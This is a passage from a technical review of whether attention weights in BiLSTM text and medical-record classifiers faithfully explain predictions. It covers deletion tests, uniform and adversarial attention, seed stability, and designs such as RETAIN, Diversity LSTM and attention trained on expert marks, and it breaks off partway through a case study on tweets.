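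A better control would erase three other variables with a similar total weight, where such a set exists, or erase variables in gradient order, as Serrano and Smith did. Measuring changes in both the prediction and the error would also help, since an influential variable can make a prediction worse.

### Erasing the marked inputs as well

When a reference set exists, the researcher can run the same deletion test on the inputs that experts marked. This shows whether the model uses those inputs, whatever their attention weights. Each sequence then needs at least three deletions of equal size: the marked positions, the most attended positions, and random positions from similar parts of the sequence. The random set should exclude the other two.

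Suppose deleting the marked words lowers the probability by 0.60, deleting the most attended words lowers it by 0.08, and deleting random words lowers it by 0.05. Then the model relies on the evidence the experts chose, but the heatmap highlights other words, as in the toy model. If the first two numbers are swapped, the most attended words do affect the prediction, and the model is using something the experts didn't mark.

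If all three drops are small, the researcher should suspect that the input repeats the evidence before concluding anything about the weights. The researcher can then delete every mention of the marked fact together, which is another reason to have annotators mark all the mentions. The researcher can also keep only the marked words. If the prediction stays the same both when the marked words are deleted and when everything else is, either part is enough on its own, and the deletions don't show which one the model relied on when it had both.

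## Comparing with uniform, retrained and adversarial attention

Deletion tests show which inputs one trained model relies on, but not whether it needed to learn its attention weights or whether training it again would produce similar ones. Training changes the weights only as far as this reduces the model's errors, so if the model predicts just as well with equal weights everywhere, little in training would have moved them towards decisive inputs. A match with expert marks may then be a by-product of something else, such as a tendency to favour rare words. If a second training run gives equally good predictions with the weights in different places, the match in the first run was partly luck.

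Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, proposed four comparisons to investigate this. They tested BiLSTMs with additive attention on classification datasets from Jain and Wallace's study. The work took roughly 250 training runs of 10 to 120 minutes each, nearly all on one graphics card, so most research groups could repeat it.

### Training with uniform weights

The cheapest comparison takes one extra training run. The researcher fixes every attention weight at $1/T$ and trains the rest of the model as usual. Wiegreffe and Pinter got these F1 scores:

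| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform attention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

"Attention is not not Explanation" concludes that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". It drops the two news datasets from its later tests and keeps SST as a borderline case.

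The smaller differences may be due to chance. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained similar BiLSTMs from ten random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights). The standard deviation of accuracy was 1.1 percentage points on SST and 0.3 on AG News, about the size of the differences in the table. It was 0.5 on anaemia and 1.4 on diabetes, where the differences in the table are larger and so probably real, although accuracy and F1 are not quite the same measure. The 20 Newsgroups test set has only 334 posts, so the difference there amounts to about three posts.

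A researcher can also put uniform weights into a finished model without retraining it, and the results can be very different. When Tutek and Šnajder did this to BiLSTMs with additive attention, F1 fell by an average of 2.3 points on AG News, 9.8 on 20 Newsgroups and 21.6 on anaemia. On diabetes it fell to zero, meaning the models identified no diabetic patients. Yet Wiegreffe and Pinter's model, which had uniform weights from the start, scored 0.706 on the same task. With uniform weights, a handful of decisive words in an 1,858-word summary share well under 1% of the attention. A finished model can't compensate for this, whereas a model trained with uniform weights can learn to amplify the signal from those words or carry it into more hidden states.

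So Wiegreffe and Pinter's rule seems right about the task but too strict about the model. The 20 Newsgroups task hardly needs learned attention, but Tutek and Šnajder's models for it did depend on their attention weights to some extent. Training with uniform weights shows whether the task pushed attention towards useful inputs, and substituting uniform weights after training shows whether the trained model depends on how its attention is distributed. Both tests are worth running, since the substitution takes almost no extra work.

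The dependence may also shrink in deeper models. On IMDb, Tutek and Šnajder found that the swap lowered performance by 10.0 points with one LSTM layer, 3.1 with two and 1.2 with three. They call these results far from conclusive.

The results of these comparisons also depend on the task. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that most of this research used LSTMs for text classification, where attention is arguably far less important than in tasks with two sequences. Translation models, for example, get substantially worse with uniform weights. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) concludes that the weights are interpretable only if they are essential to the prediction and don't reduce to a gate. In a classifier that reads a single text, the score for $h_t$ depends only on $h_t$, so attention scales each hidden state by a number computed mostly from that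 state, much as an LSTM's own gates do. With a second text, such as a question, the weights also depend on that text. The comparison is therefore still worth running on a question-answering model after a null result on film reviews.

### Training again from other random seeds

The next comparison repeats the training with everything unchanged except the seed. For two sets of weights $a$ and $b$ on the same text, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

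$$\text{JSD}(a, b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t a_t \ln\frac{a_t}{m_t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t b_t \ln\frac{b_t}{m_t}, \qquad m_t = \frac{a_t + b_t}{2}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between two sets of attention weights reaches its maximum of 0.69 when no position has nonzero weight in both. If one run gives three words the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the JSD is 0.31.

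Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different seeds and plotted the largest divergence from the base model's weights for each text. On SST, the weights were surprisingly stable. On the diabetes data, the weights for patients without the diagnosis were close to arbitrary, probably because a summary with no sign of diabetes has no particular words for the attention to concentrate on. If so, the instability is weak evidence about the weights for diabetic patients. This is a good reason to report stability separately for each class.

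Other studies found less stability. Madhyastha and Jain compared attention across their ten seeds for convolutional networks as well as BiLSTMs. They singled out the diabetes dataset as especially unstable, and the BiLSTMs were somewhat less stable than the convolutional networks. In *SEAT*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) made the same kind of plot for a different recurrent encoder. On SST and a hate speech dataset, the divergences had heavy tails, so the weights changed a lot for some sentences. The disagreement about SST may come from the different encoders, or from plotting the largest divergence, which can rise but not fall as seeds are added. The average over all pairs of runs doesn't have this upward bias.

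Madhyastha and Jain also compared the top 20% of words in each run, using the Jaccard distance (one minus the fraction of words in either set that appear in both). They report that 40–60% of the most important units differed between seeds. If these figures are Jaccard distances, the runs agreed much more than chance would predict, since two random selections of 20% of the words would have a distance of about 89%. At a distance of 40%, two runs share 75% of their top words, and at 60% they share 57%.

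Attention weights can differ between runs and still be faithful, because the runs may produce models that really do rely on different words. Madhyastha and Jain found a similar instability in gradients and in LIME, which uses only a model's outputs. This supports the idea that the models themselves differ, although LIME has some randomness of its own. Whatever the cause, if the weights from one run agree with experts, that result applies only to that run.

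Two sets of weights can also be far apart and agree equally well with the experts. In the three-word example, if an expert marked the first two words, both runs have an attention mass of 0.9 despite the JSD of 0.31. Conversely, weights can be stable across runs without favouring the words the experts marked. Tutek and Šnajder's dot-product attention converged to uniform weights every time until they changed its initialisation. Ten such models would have a JSD near zero and a lift of 1, so anyone who reports the JSD should report the lift too.

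When models have several attention heads, the researcher should match the heads across runs by what they attend to, or compare their averages. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked heads that attend to the previous word in Transformers and found that they appeared at about the same point in training across seeds, but in different places in the network. If recurrent models behave similarly, comparing head 7 of one run with head 7 of another would make the weights look less stable than they are.

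### Giving the weights to a model that sees single words

A high weight on $h_t$ may reflect a word several positions away. Wiegreffe and Pinter's third comparison helps with this problem. They replaced the BiLSTM with a small network that processes each word separately, and averaged its outputs using a fixed set of weights:

$$c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \tanh(W x_t + b)$$

The weights $a_t$ come from another model and stay fixed while the small network trains. If the BiLSTM attended to "the" because the hidden state there held information about "bar", the small network would receive only "the". Good performance therefore suggests that the weights fall on words that are informative in themselves.

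| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| BiLSTM's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |

The BiLSTM's weights gave the highest F1 of the three on every dataset. On diabetes, they raised F1 from 0.404 to 0.753, close to the full BiLSTM's 0.775. The SST scores are too close to mean much. Wiegreffe and Pinter take the results as evidence that the weights aren't arbitrary and capture some model-independent measure of word importance.

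The weights could also help the small network without marking any evidence. The BiLSTM reads the whole text before it computes them, so they can carry information about its prediction. If it put most of its attention on a comma in every positive review and on a full stop in every negative one, the small network would learn to predict the label from the punctuation and would score well. Nothing suggests that this happened here, but a reference set makes it easy to check, because such weights would have a low lift.

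The F1 scores also measure how well the small network predicts the correct label, so they show that the attended words are useful for the task, but not that the BiLSTM used them. Training the small network to reproduce the BiLSTM's predictions, including its mistakes, would test more directly whether the BiLSTM used those words.

### Searching for other weights, one text at a time

If very different weights would have led to the same prediction, it is harder to argue that the original weights explain it. Jain and Wallace searched for such weights in each text separately. They kept the hidden states fixed and looked for weights $\tilde{a}$ that solve

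$$\max_{\tilde{a}} \; \text{JSD}(\tilde{a}, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\tilde{a}), \hat{y}(a)\big) \le \epsilon$$

with $\epsilon = 0.01$ for text classification and 0.05 for question answering. (In practice they searched for several sets of weights at once and also pushed these apart from each other.) For many texts, they found weights with a JSD near the maximum, in some cases even though the original weights had a sharp peak. The diabetic patients were again an exception, with a low JSD.

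It isn't surprising that the search usually succeeds. A two-class classifier gives each text a single score, which is the weighted average of the scores that its positions would get alone. Here is an invented text of four words:

| Word | Score alone | Original weight | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.85 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| C | 1 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| D | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
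| Whole text | | 1.90 | 1.90 |

The alternative gives no weight to the word that had 85% of the attention, yet the prediction is identical and the JSD is 0.53. Constructing such an alternative requires only one other word that scores above 1.90 and one that scores below it. Real reviews are much longer, so they usually contain many such words.

This makes a failed search more informative than a successful one. If only a few words in a diabetic patient's summary raise the score, no combination of the other words can reach the same score, so the search cannot move the attention elsewhere.

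With a reference set, the researcher can check exactly, without any search, whether weights that ignore the marked positions could reproduce the prediction. They can't if the model predicts the positive class and no unmarked position scores as high as the whole text. In the invented text, this condition holds if the expert marked A and B, since C and D score at most 1. It doesn't hold if the expert marked only A, but B may then score highly only because its hidden state contains information about A.

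### Training a second model to attend elsewhere

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the layer that computes them. Nobody had shown that a trained attention layer could produce the alternative weights, let alone do so for every text with one set of parameters. Jain and Wallace concede that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their weights.

For their fourth comparison, Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a whole second model to copy the first one's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, it minimises

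$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_{\text{new}}, \hat{y}_{\text{base}}) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(a_{\text{new}} \,\|\, a_{\text{base}})$$

where KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes them apart. These are the most accurate of the second models whose weights differed from the original's by an average JSD of at least 0.4:

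| Dataset | JSD from the original weights | TVD from the original predictions | F1 of second model | F1 of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Anaemia | 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.942 | 0.938 |
| SST | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.823 | 0.831 |
| IMDb | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.906 | 0.902 |

On diabetes, the predicted probability changed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points. Some change is unavoidable, because even a second model with $\lambda = 0$, which only copies the predictions, had a TVD of 0.012 and a JSD of 0.098. Pushing the weights further apart, to a JSD of 0.646, reduced F1 on diabetes to 0.690. On IMDb, though, a second model reached a JSD of 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905.

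The diabetes average can hide a low JSD for diabetic patients, because 80% of the test patients don't have the diagnosis. If the JSD were 0.50 for them and 0.05 for the diabetic patients, the average would still be 0.41. Wiegreffe and Pinter's separate plots for the two classes suggest such a difference, since the predictions for diabetic patients start to change early as the attention moves away from the original.

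Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that most of their curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but argue that searching for alternative weights separately for each text greatly exaggerates how easy it is. For the review fragment "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", Jain and Wallace's method moved all the attention to a single word, while Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial model kept several words above 0.1.

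Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave a second model's weights to the small word-by-word network. F1 was far below the result with the original BiLSTM's weights on diabetes (0.503), SST (0.592) and IMDb (0.700), but not on anaemia (0.932). On SST and IMDb it was even below the result with uniform weights. They take this as evidence that the alternative weights are not equally good explanations. That seems fair, but the result also shows that a BiLSTM can be accurate while its heatmap highlights words that are nearly useless on their own, presumably because the hidden states at those words hold evidence from elsewhere in the text.

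Tutek and Šnajder repeated the experiment and were reluctant to draw conclusions from it. A second model trained to copy the first model's predictions also copies its mistakes, which may steer it towards the same words and make attention look harder to change than it is. Without known rationales, nobody can tell whether a high JSD means that the second model found different good evidence or is attending to irrelevant words.

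A reference set removes the second difficulty. If the second model's attention mass on the marked words stays high, the weights have moved from some of the evidence to other evidence. If the lift drops to about 1 while the predictions stay the same, the model can make those predictions without attention that agrees with the experts.

Developers can also train attention to hide a model's reliance on an input, as Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) report in *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of this debate.

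### Can several explanations be valid at once?

The two papers disagree most about what can be concluded from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace show two heatmaps for a review containing the phrase "a waste of time". One highlights "waste" and the other highlights "was", but the model's output is the same. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible, so showing either heatmap as the explanation is misleading. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides an explanation, not the only one, and that a second explanation doesn't make the first false. Jain and Wallace allow that several explanations may exist, but think a model should then highlight all of them.

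Jacovi and Goldberg trace the dispute to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace's argument relies on the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. Wiegreffe and Pinter's relies more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the merits of these assumptions open, but the second is clearly false in general. Two spam filters could agree on every email although one uses the sender's address and the other uses the text, and faithful explanations of the two would have to differ. So a second model attending to other words doesn't show that the first model's heatmap is wrong.

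A more basic objection is that changing the weights by hand proves nothing. Bibal and colleagues cite one paper for the claim that the result is no longer a trained model, and another for the claim that the link between attention and output can't be isolated from the rest of the network. This objection seems too strong, because holding the hidden states fixed while changing the weights is a well-defined calculation that shows whether the output depends on how the weights are distributed. It can't show what a trained attention layer would do, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's second model was a sensible way to address that limitation.

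Separating two situations resolves much of the disagreement. In the first, a text contains the same evidence twice, like the invented post with two mentions of a goalkeeper. Attention on either mention is then a good partial explanation, and Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that the two can coexist. In the second, a BiLSTM has copied the evidence from "waste" into the hidden state at "was". The prediction then depends on "waste" under both sets of weights, so the heatmap that highlights "was" highlights the wrong word. Deleting the highlighted words can distinguish these situations, but neither paper's search can, because both compare only weights and outputs.

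Jain and Wallace's evidence supports the claim that, for many texts, the prediction doesn't depend on which words receive the attention weight. A heatmap alone is therefore weak evidence about which words mattered, though their results don't show that the original heatmaps pick out the wrong words. Wiegreffe and Pinter's evidence supports the claim that ordinary training tends to put attention on useful words, most clearly in the diabetes data, but it doesn't establish that the model relied on those words in any particular text.

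In a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023), Jain and Wiegreffe later agreed that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, depending on the dataset and model. Jain still asked whether attention reveals which of several valid causes the model used. The talk also gives a second reading of the trained adversaries' curves, in which the small changes in prediction and large variation between seeds count against using attention as a faithful explanation, even where the curves rise quickly.

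*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reads Jain and Wallace's result in its weaker form, that observing one attention pattern doesn't prove that the pattern is necessary or the only valid explanation.

### Reporting agreement as a range over seeds

Since retraining can move the weights, the agreement with experts should come from several runs, all scored on the same texts with the same reference set. Suppose ten runs of a medical coding model give lifts of 3.4, 3.1, 2.9, 3.3, 1.2, 3.0, 3.2, 1.1, 2.8 and 3.1. The mean is 2.7, which describes none of the runs well. Eight of them agree with the experts about equally, and two hardly agree at all. If the hospital uses the first run, the results could look like this:

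| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| F1 with learned attention, ten runs | median 0.78, range 0.76 to 0.80 |
| F1 with uniform attention, ten runs | median 0.71, range 0.69 to 0.73 |
| Lift of the model in use | 3.4, 95% interval 3.2 to 3.6 |
| Lift over ten runs | median 3.05, range 1.1 to 3.4, two runs below 1.5 |
| Average JSD between pairs of runs | 0.12 with the diagnosis, 0.41 without |

The interval in the third row comes from resampling the test texts, and it can't replace the range in the fourth. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a study of non-recurrent models, reports both because the interval reflects the uncertainty about one trained model, while the spread over the study's three seeds shows how much of a difference between models would remain after retraining. In the invented example, a narrow interval around 3.4 would not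 show that one run in five hardly agrees with the experts.

Three seeds can easily miss a minority of bad runs. If the runs are independent, the next one has a 1 in 4 chance of scoring below all three, compared with 1 in 11 after ten runs. The results should include every run that reaches the planned accuracy, even those with implausible heatmaps. Anyone who chooses which run to put into use by its agreement with the experts should not then present that agreement as a finding.

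Researchers who present individual heatmaps can show the same text under every seed, or report how many runs put the highest weight on a marked word. If nine runs out of ten do so, that supports a claim about how this kind of model handles the text. A heatmap from one run supports a claim only about that model, and only to the extent that the deletion tests on it confirm the claim.

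## Changing the model so that attention follows decisive inputs

A model that fails these checks may still predict well, so its developers may want to repair it. To bring attention closer to the inputs that experts marked as decisive, they can redesign the network so that each weight applies to one input or something close to it, or they can train the weights on the experts' marks. Comparing the weights with the marks still tests a redesigned model, because it wasn't trained on them. If the model was trained on the marks, a match mostly shows that the training worked.

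### Weights that multiply the inputs

In ordinary attention, a recurrent network produces the hidden states and a small layer computes weights over them. In *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016), a model for medical records, the recurrent networks produce only the weights, which then multiply the inputs.

Each visit $j$ is a vector $x_j$, with a 1 for every diagnosis, drug or procedure code in that visit's record and a 0 for every other code. The prediction takes four steps:

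$$v_j = W_{emb}\, x_j$$

$$\alpha_j = \text{softmax}_j(w_\alpha^\top g_j + b_\alpha), \qquad \beta_j = \tanh(W_\beta h_j + b_\beta)$$

$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j\, \beta_j \odot v_j$$

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top c + b)$$

The first line sets each visit's embedding $v_j$ to the sum of its codes' embeddings. Two recurrent networks read these visit embeddings from the latest visit back to the first and produce the hidden states $g_j$ and $h_j$. The visit weights $\alpha_j$ come from $g_j$ and sum to 1 over the visits. The variable weights $\beta_j$ come from $h_j$ and are vectors with entries between −1 and 1. Despite the name "variable weights", each entry multiplies one coordinate of $v_j$, not one code.

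The hidden states appear only in the second line, so a weight on Tuesday's visit multiplies Tuesday's codes and nothing else. Everything after the weights is a sum, so the score inside $\sigma$ splits into the constant $b$ and one term for each code at each visit:

$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\, w^\top\big(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\big)\, x_{j,k}$$

Here $W_{emb}[:,k]$ is the embedding of code $k$. Choi and colleagues call $\omega_{j,k}$ the contribution of code $k$ at visit $j$. Unlike an ordinary attention weight, it can be positive or negative.

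### A patient with two visits

Suppose a small RETAIN model predicts heart failure using two-number embeddings, with $w = (1, 1)$ and $b = -1$. The patient's record lists heart valve disease at visit 1, and an irregular heartbeat and an anticoagulant (a blood thinner) at visit 2.

| Code | Visit | $\alpha_j$ | $\beta_j$ | Embedding | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart valve disease | 1 | 0.3 | (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 2) | 0.3 × (1 + 1) = 0.60 |
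| Irregular heartbeat | 2 | 0.7 | (0.8, −0.5) | (3, 0) | 0.7 × (2.4 + 0) = 1.68 |
| Anticoagulant | 2 | 0.7 | (0.8, −0.5) | (0, 2) | 0.7 × (0 − 1) = −0.70 |

The contributions add up to 1.58. Adding $b$ gives a score of 0.58, which is a probability of 0.64.

Choi and colleagues say that finding the influential visits is simply a matter of looking for the largest $\alpha_j$. That seems to give the weights too much credit. If the anticoagulant had contributed −1.68, visit 2 would have added nothing to the score overall, despite its weight of 0.7. The contributions are therefore better to compare with a reference set. If an expert marked the two diagnoses as decisive, they would account for 2.28 of the 2.98 in absolute contributions, or 77%. Two codes out of three would get 67% by chance, so the lift is only 1.15.

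### What RETAIN leaves unexplained

The contribution formula is exact only while the weights stay fixed, and recurrent networks compute those weights from the patient's codes. Deleting the anticoagulant removes its contribution of −0.70, which by the formula alone would raise the score from 0.58 to 1.28. But the networks would also recompute the weights from the changed record. If they now give $\alpha = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $\beta_2 = (0.6, -0.2)$, with $\beta_1$ unchanged, valve disease contributes 1.00 and the irregular heartbeat 0.90, so the score is 0.90. The deletion then raises the score by 0.32, less than half of the 0.70 given by the formula.

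A published case shows the same kind of indirect effect. Choi and colleagues plotted the contributions for one patient who had skin complaints for some time and then heart problems. The skin codes contributed little, and the recent heart codes contributed a lot. When they added two heart drugs to the record, the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. The drugs made negative contributions, but the contributions of valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit also shrank. Those diagnoses hadn't changed, so the drugs must have reduced their contributions through the weights.

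Reversing the order of this patient's visits lowered the predicted risk to 9.0%, although the codes were the same. A logistic regression on code counts would have predicted the same risk for both orders. In RETAIN, the order of visits affects the prediction only through the weights, which are the part of the model that nobody can read directly.

In principle, a code could decide the prediction while contributing nothing to it directly, for example by changing the sign of $\beta$ for other visits. If RETAIN were applied to text, negation could work this way. In "not good", the word "good" might get a negative contribution and "not" one close to zero. An expert who marked both words as decisive would then find only "good" in the contributions, although the model had used both. To find such codes, one can delete each code in turn, rerun the whole model and compare the change in the prediction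 with the code's contribution. A large difference reveals a code that works through the weights.

RETAIN's design did not visibly reduce accuracy. On 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 who did not, its AUC was 0.8705, against 0.8706 for a plain recurrent model and 0.8624 for ordinary attention over recurrent states. The standard errors were about 0.008. Logistic regression scored 0.79.

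*Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* (2020) adapts RETAIN to forecast blood glucose for people with diabetes, and finds no benefit from reading the data backwards. When the inputs are measurements instead of codes, an input's contribution also depends on which value is set to zero. If glucose is rescaled so that the average reading is 0, an average reading always contributes 0, even when a normal value is the informative fact about the patient.

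*Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes* compares five physicians' ratings of risk factors with the scores from RETAIN and other models. RETAIN's correlation with a physician averaged 0.57, close to the 0.59 average for the physician who agreed least with the other four. But logistic regression reached 0.52, so little of the agreement depends on RETAIN's attention.

RETAIN-style models remain in use, and the review *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* suggests them for cancer records. The review notes that the reliability of attention is debated, but it also says attention highlights the chemotherapy cycles "driving a prediction". RETAIN's contributions come closer to supporting that claim than its visit weights do, and a deletion test would come closer still.

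### Keeping the hidden states apart

Other designs keep attention over hidden states but are meant to make each state more specific. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues proposed two such designs in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, after finding that an LSTM's hidden states all point in similar directions.

Their Orthogonal LSTM removes from each new state whatever it shares with the sum of the earlier ones. If $\hat{h}_t$ is the state that an ordinary LSTM would produce and $s_t$ is the sum of the states before it, then

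$$h_t = \hat{h}_t - \frac{\hat{h}_t \cdot s_t}{s_t \cdot s_t}\, s_t$$

The Diversity LSTM is more flexible. It leaves the LSTM as it is and adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y) + \lambda\, \text{conicity}(h_1, \dots, h_T)$$

Conicity measures how alike the hidden states are, so the penalty pushes them to point in different directions. With the penalty, conicity on IMDb film reviews fell from 0.69 to 0.08, and accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.5%. Accuracy fell most on questions about CNN news articles, from 63.1% to 58.2%.

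Mohankumar and colleagues then measured how much attention fell on the words each model needed. To find these words, they trained a second network for each model, a rationale generator, to pick a small set of words from which the model could still predict the label. The table gives the attention mass on these words and the lift, which was calculated from the published averages.

| Dataset | LSTM, mass | LSTM, lift | Diversity LSTM, mass | Diversity LSTM, lift |
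|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.348 | 1.5 | 0.624 | 3.6 |
| IMDb | 0.472 | 2.2 | 0.761 | 4.5 |
| Yelp | 0.438 | 2.5 | 0.574 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | 0.346 | 2.1 | 0.396 | 1.7 |
| Anaemia | 0.611 | 3.2 | 0.739 | 3.1 |
| Diabetes | 0.742 | 1.6 | 0.825 | 2.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.627 | 2.9 | 0.884 | 5.1 |
| Tweets about drug reactions | 0.284 | 1.3 | 0.764 | 2.5 |

The mass rose on all eight datasets, by an average of 53.5% relative to the ordinary LSTM, or 37% without the tweets. On Amazon reviews and the anaemia records, the generator picked more words for the Diversity LSTM than for the ordinary one, and the lift fell slightly. So the improvement is real on six datasets and doubtful on these two.

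No person marked these words, and each model had its own set, so the result is closer to a test of faithfulness than to a comparison with experts. In a separate evaluation, Mohankumar and colleagues had fifteen computer science graduates compare heatmaps from the two models for 200 examples from each of four datasets. A majority preferred the Diversity LSTM's heatmap in 72% of the Yelp reviews, 62% of the SNLI sentence pairs, 88% of the Quora question pairs and 99% of a set of simple artificial questions.

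Punctuation is probably part of the reason. It makes up 11% of the tokens in Yelp reviews, but received 28.6% of the LSTM's attention and only 3.1% of the Diversity LSTM's. On Amazon reviews, its share of attention fell from 34.0% to 13.8%, which is still more than the 10.5% that uniform weights would give it.

Shuffling the weights also changed the Diversity LSTM's predictions much more. The design almost guarantees this, because moving the weights changes the average more when the hidden states differ. The result doesn't show that each state represents its own word. A network whose state at position $t$ held only the word at $t-1$ could have very low conicity, yet every peak in its heatmap would be one word too late. The generator's words are better evidence, because the model has to predict from the words themselves.

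For some tasks, a simpler solution is to process each word separately before the attention layer. Mohankumar and colleagues also tested a network that does this. Its accuracy was 80.1% on SST and 88.3% on IMDb, about the same as the Diversity LSTM's 80.0% and 88.5%, so a developer who would accept the Diversity LSTM for these reviews could use this network instead. On the diabetes records it did worse, scoring 85.4% against the Diversity LSTM's 92.0%.

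### Tying each hidden state to its own word

Tutek and Šnajder aimed more directly at the link between a state and its word. Write $e_t$ for the embedding of word $t$ and $r_t$ for the BiLSTM's output there. They tried four changes:

- **Concatenation** places the two side by side, so that $h_t = [r_t; e_t]$.
- **A residual connection** adds them, so that $h_t = r_t + e_t$.
- **Tying** keeps $h_t = r_t$ but adds the penalty $\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_t \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$ to the loss.
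- **Masked-word training** hides 15% of the words and also trains the network to recover them from the hidden states.

They trained each version five times and measured how far F1 fell when they shuffled the trained weights. These are the results for additive attention:

| Version | IMDb, F1 | IMDb, drop after shuffling | 20 Newsgroups, F1 | 20 Newsgroups, drop after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
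| Unchanged BiLSTM | 88.3 | 13.4 | 90.9 | 14.1 |
| Concatenation | 88.3 | 14.0 | 91.3 | 28.2 |
| Tying | 87.1 | 43.3 | 91.4 | 43.2 |
| Masked-word training | 87.5 | 26.5 | 91.5 | 66.0 |

Tying and masked-word training made the predictions depend far more on where the weights fall, and lowered F1 by about one point or not at all. The average word alone also supported the predicted class less strongly. When Tutek and Šnajder put all the attention on one word at a time, the average probability of the predicted class on news articles fell from 0.89 to 0.62 with tying. On IMDb it fell from 0.63 to 0.53, where 0.5 would mean that a typical word gives no indication of the class.

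Concatenation had much less effect than tying, and residual connections gave similar results to concatenation, probably because both add the word to the hidden state without removing anything. On SST, the residual states shared more information with their own words than the tied states did (5.06 against 4.87 on Tutek and Šnajder's measure, and 2.32 for the unchanged BiLSTM). Yet shuffling hurt the SST models with concatenation barely more than the unchanged ones. A heatmap works only if each state holds its own word and leaves out most of the others, and tying penalises states that fail to do either.

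Full tying would make $h_t$ equal to $e_t$, so the BiLSTM would contribute nothing. A model of film reviews would then have trouble with "not good", because the state for "good" would carry no information about "not". Masked-word training, by contrast, encourages some mixing between words, because a network can recover a hidden word only from its neighbours. The measured improvement must therefore come from the other demands this training places on the states.

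Tutek and Šnajder don't claim that either method is sufficient. Most of their datasets had no human rationales, so they could show that the weights mattered more but not that they fell on better words. That comparison is easy to add with a reference set, and the test is fair because none of these methods uses the expert marks. A high lift in a tied model is better evidence about the marked words themselves than it would be in an ordinary BiLSTM, and deleting those words can confirm it.

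### Training the weights on expert marks

The more direct repair is to tell the model where to attend. If experts marked $d$ positions in a sequence, the target distribution $A$ gives each of them $1/d$ and every other position 0. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{label} + \lambda \sum_{t} A_t \ln \frac{A_t}{a_t}$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the label. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model's weights $a$ from the target, where positions with $A_t = 0$ add nothing. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much the divergence counts.

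This loss is stricter than attention mass because the model has to attend to every marked word to keep it low. If experts marked two words, weights of 0.25 on each give a divergence of 0.69, while weights of 0.49 and 0.01 give 1.97, although the mass is 0.5 both times. If a coder stopped marking after the first mention of a diagnosis, the loss pulls attention away from later mentions that are just as good, so exhaustive marks matter even more in training than in a check.

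Zhong and colleagues used this loss on the BiLSTM that predicts whether one thing in a sentence is good or bad for another. For pairs with no such relation, the target attention was uniform over the sentence. Performance rose by 4 to 8 points across their tasks, including those on a second corpus, MPQA, and a small number of annotated sentences produced half of the gain.

Besides measuring agreement with the marks, they masked each word in turn, found the one whose masking lowered the model's confidence most, and counted how far down the attention ranking it came. After training, attention pointed to the most influential word on the good-or-bad corpus but not on MPQA. Rationales averaged fewer than two words in the good-or-bad corpus and more than four in MPQA. Longer rationales contain words that the model doesn't need, so attention trained to cover all of them will be a poorer guide to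 the necessary words.

### Tweets by gang-involved youth

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019) used the same loss for a more practical purpose in *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain*. Social work researchers wanted to find tweets in which young people in Chicago gangs expressed aggression or grief, so that outreach workers could step in before any violence. Wrongly labeling a tweet as aggressive could harm someone from a group that the police already watch closely.

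An existing convolutional model often relied on words such as "a" and "on" to predict aggression. Domain experts therefore looked for the smallest set of words that made each aggressive tweet aggressive, and found such words in 274 of 329 tweets. The rest depended on context, such as a picture or an exchange between rivals. The researchers then trained an LSTM with attention, once on labels alone and once with the divergence term at $\lambda = 4$.

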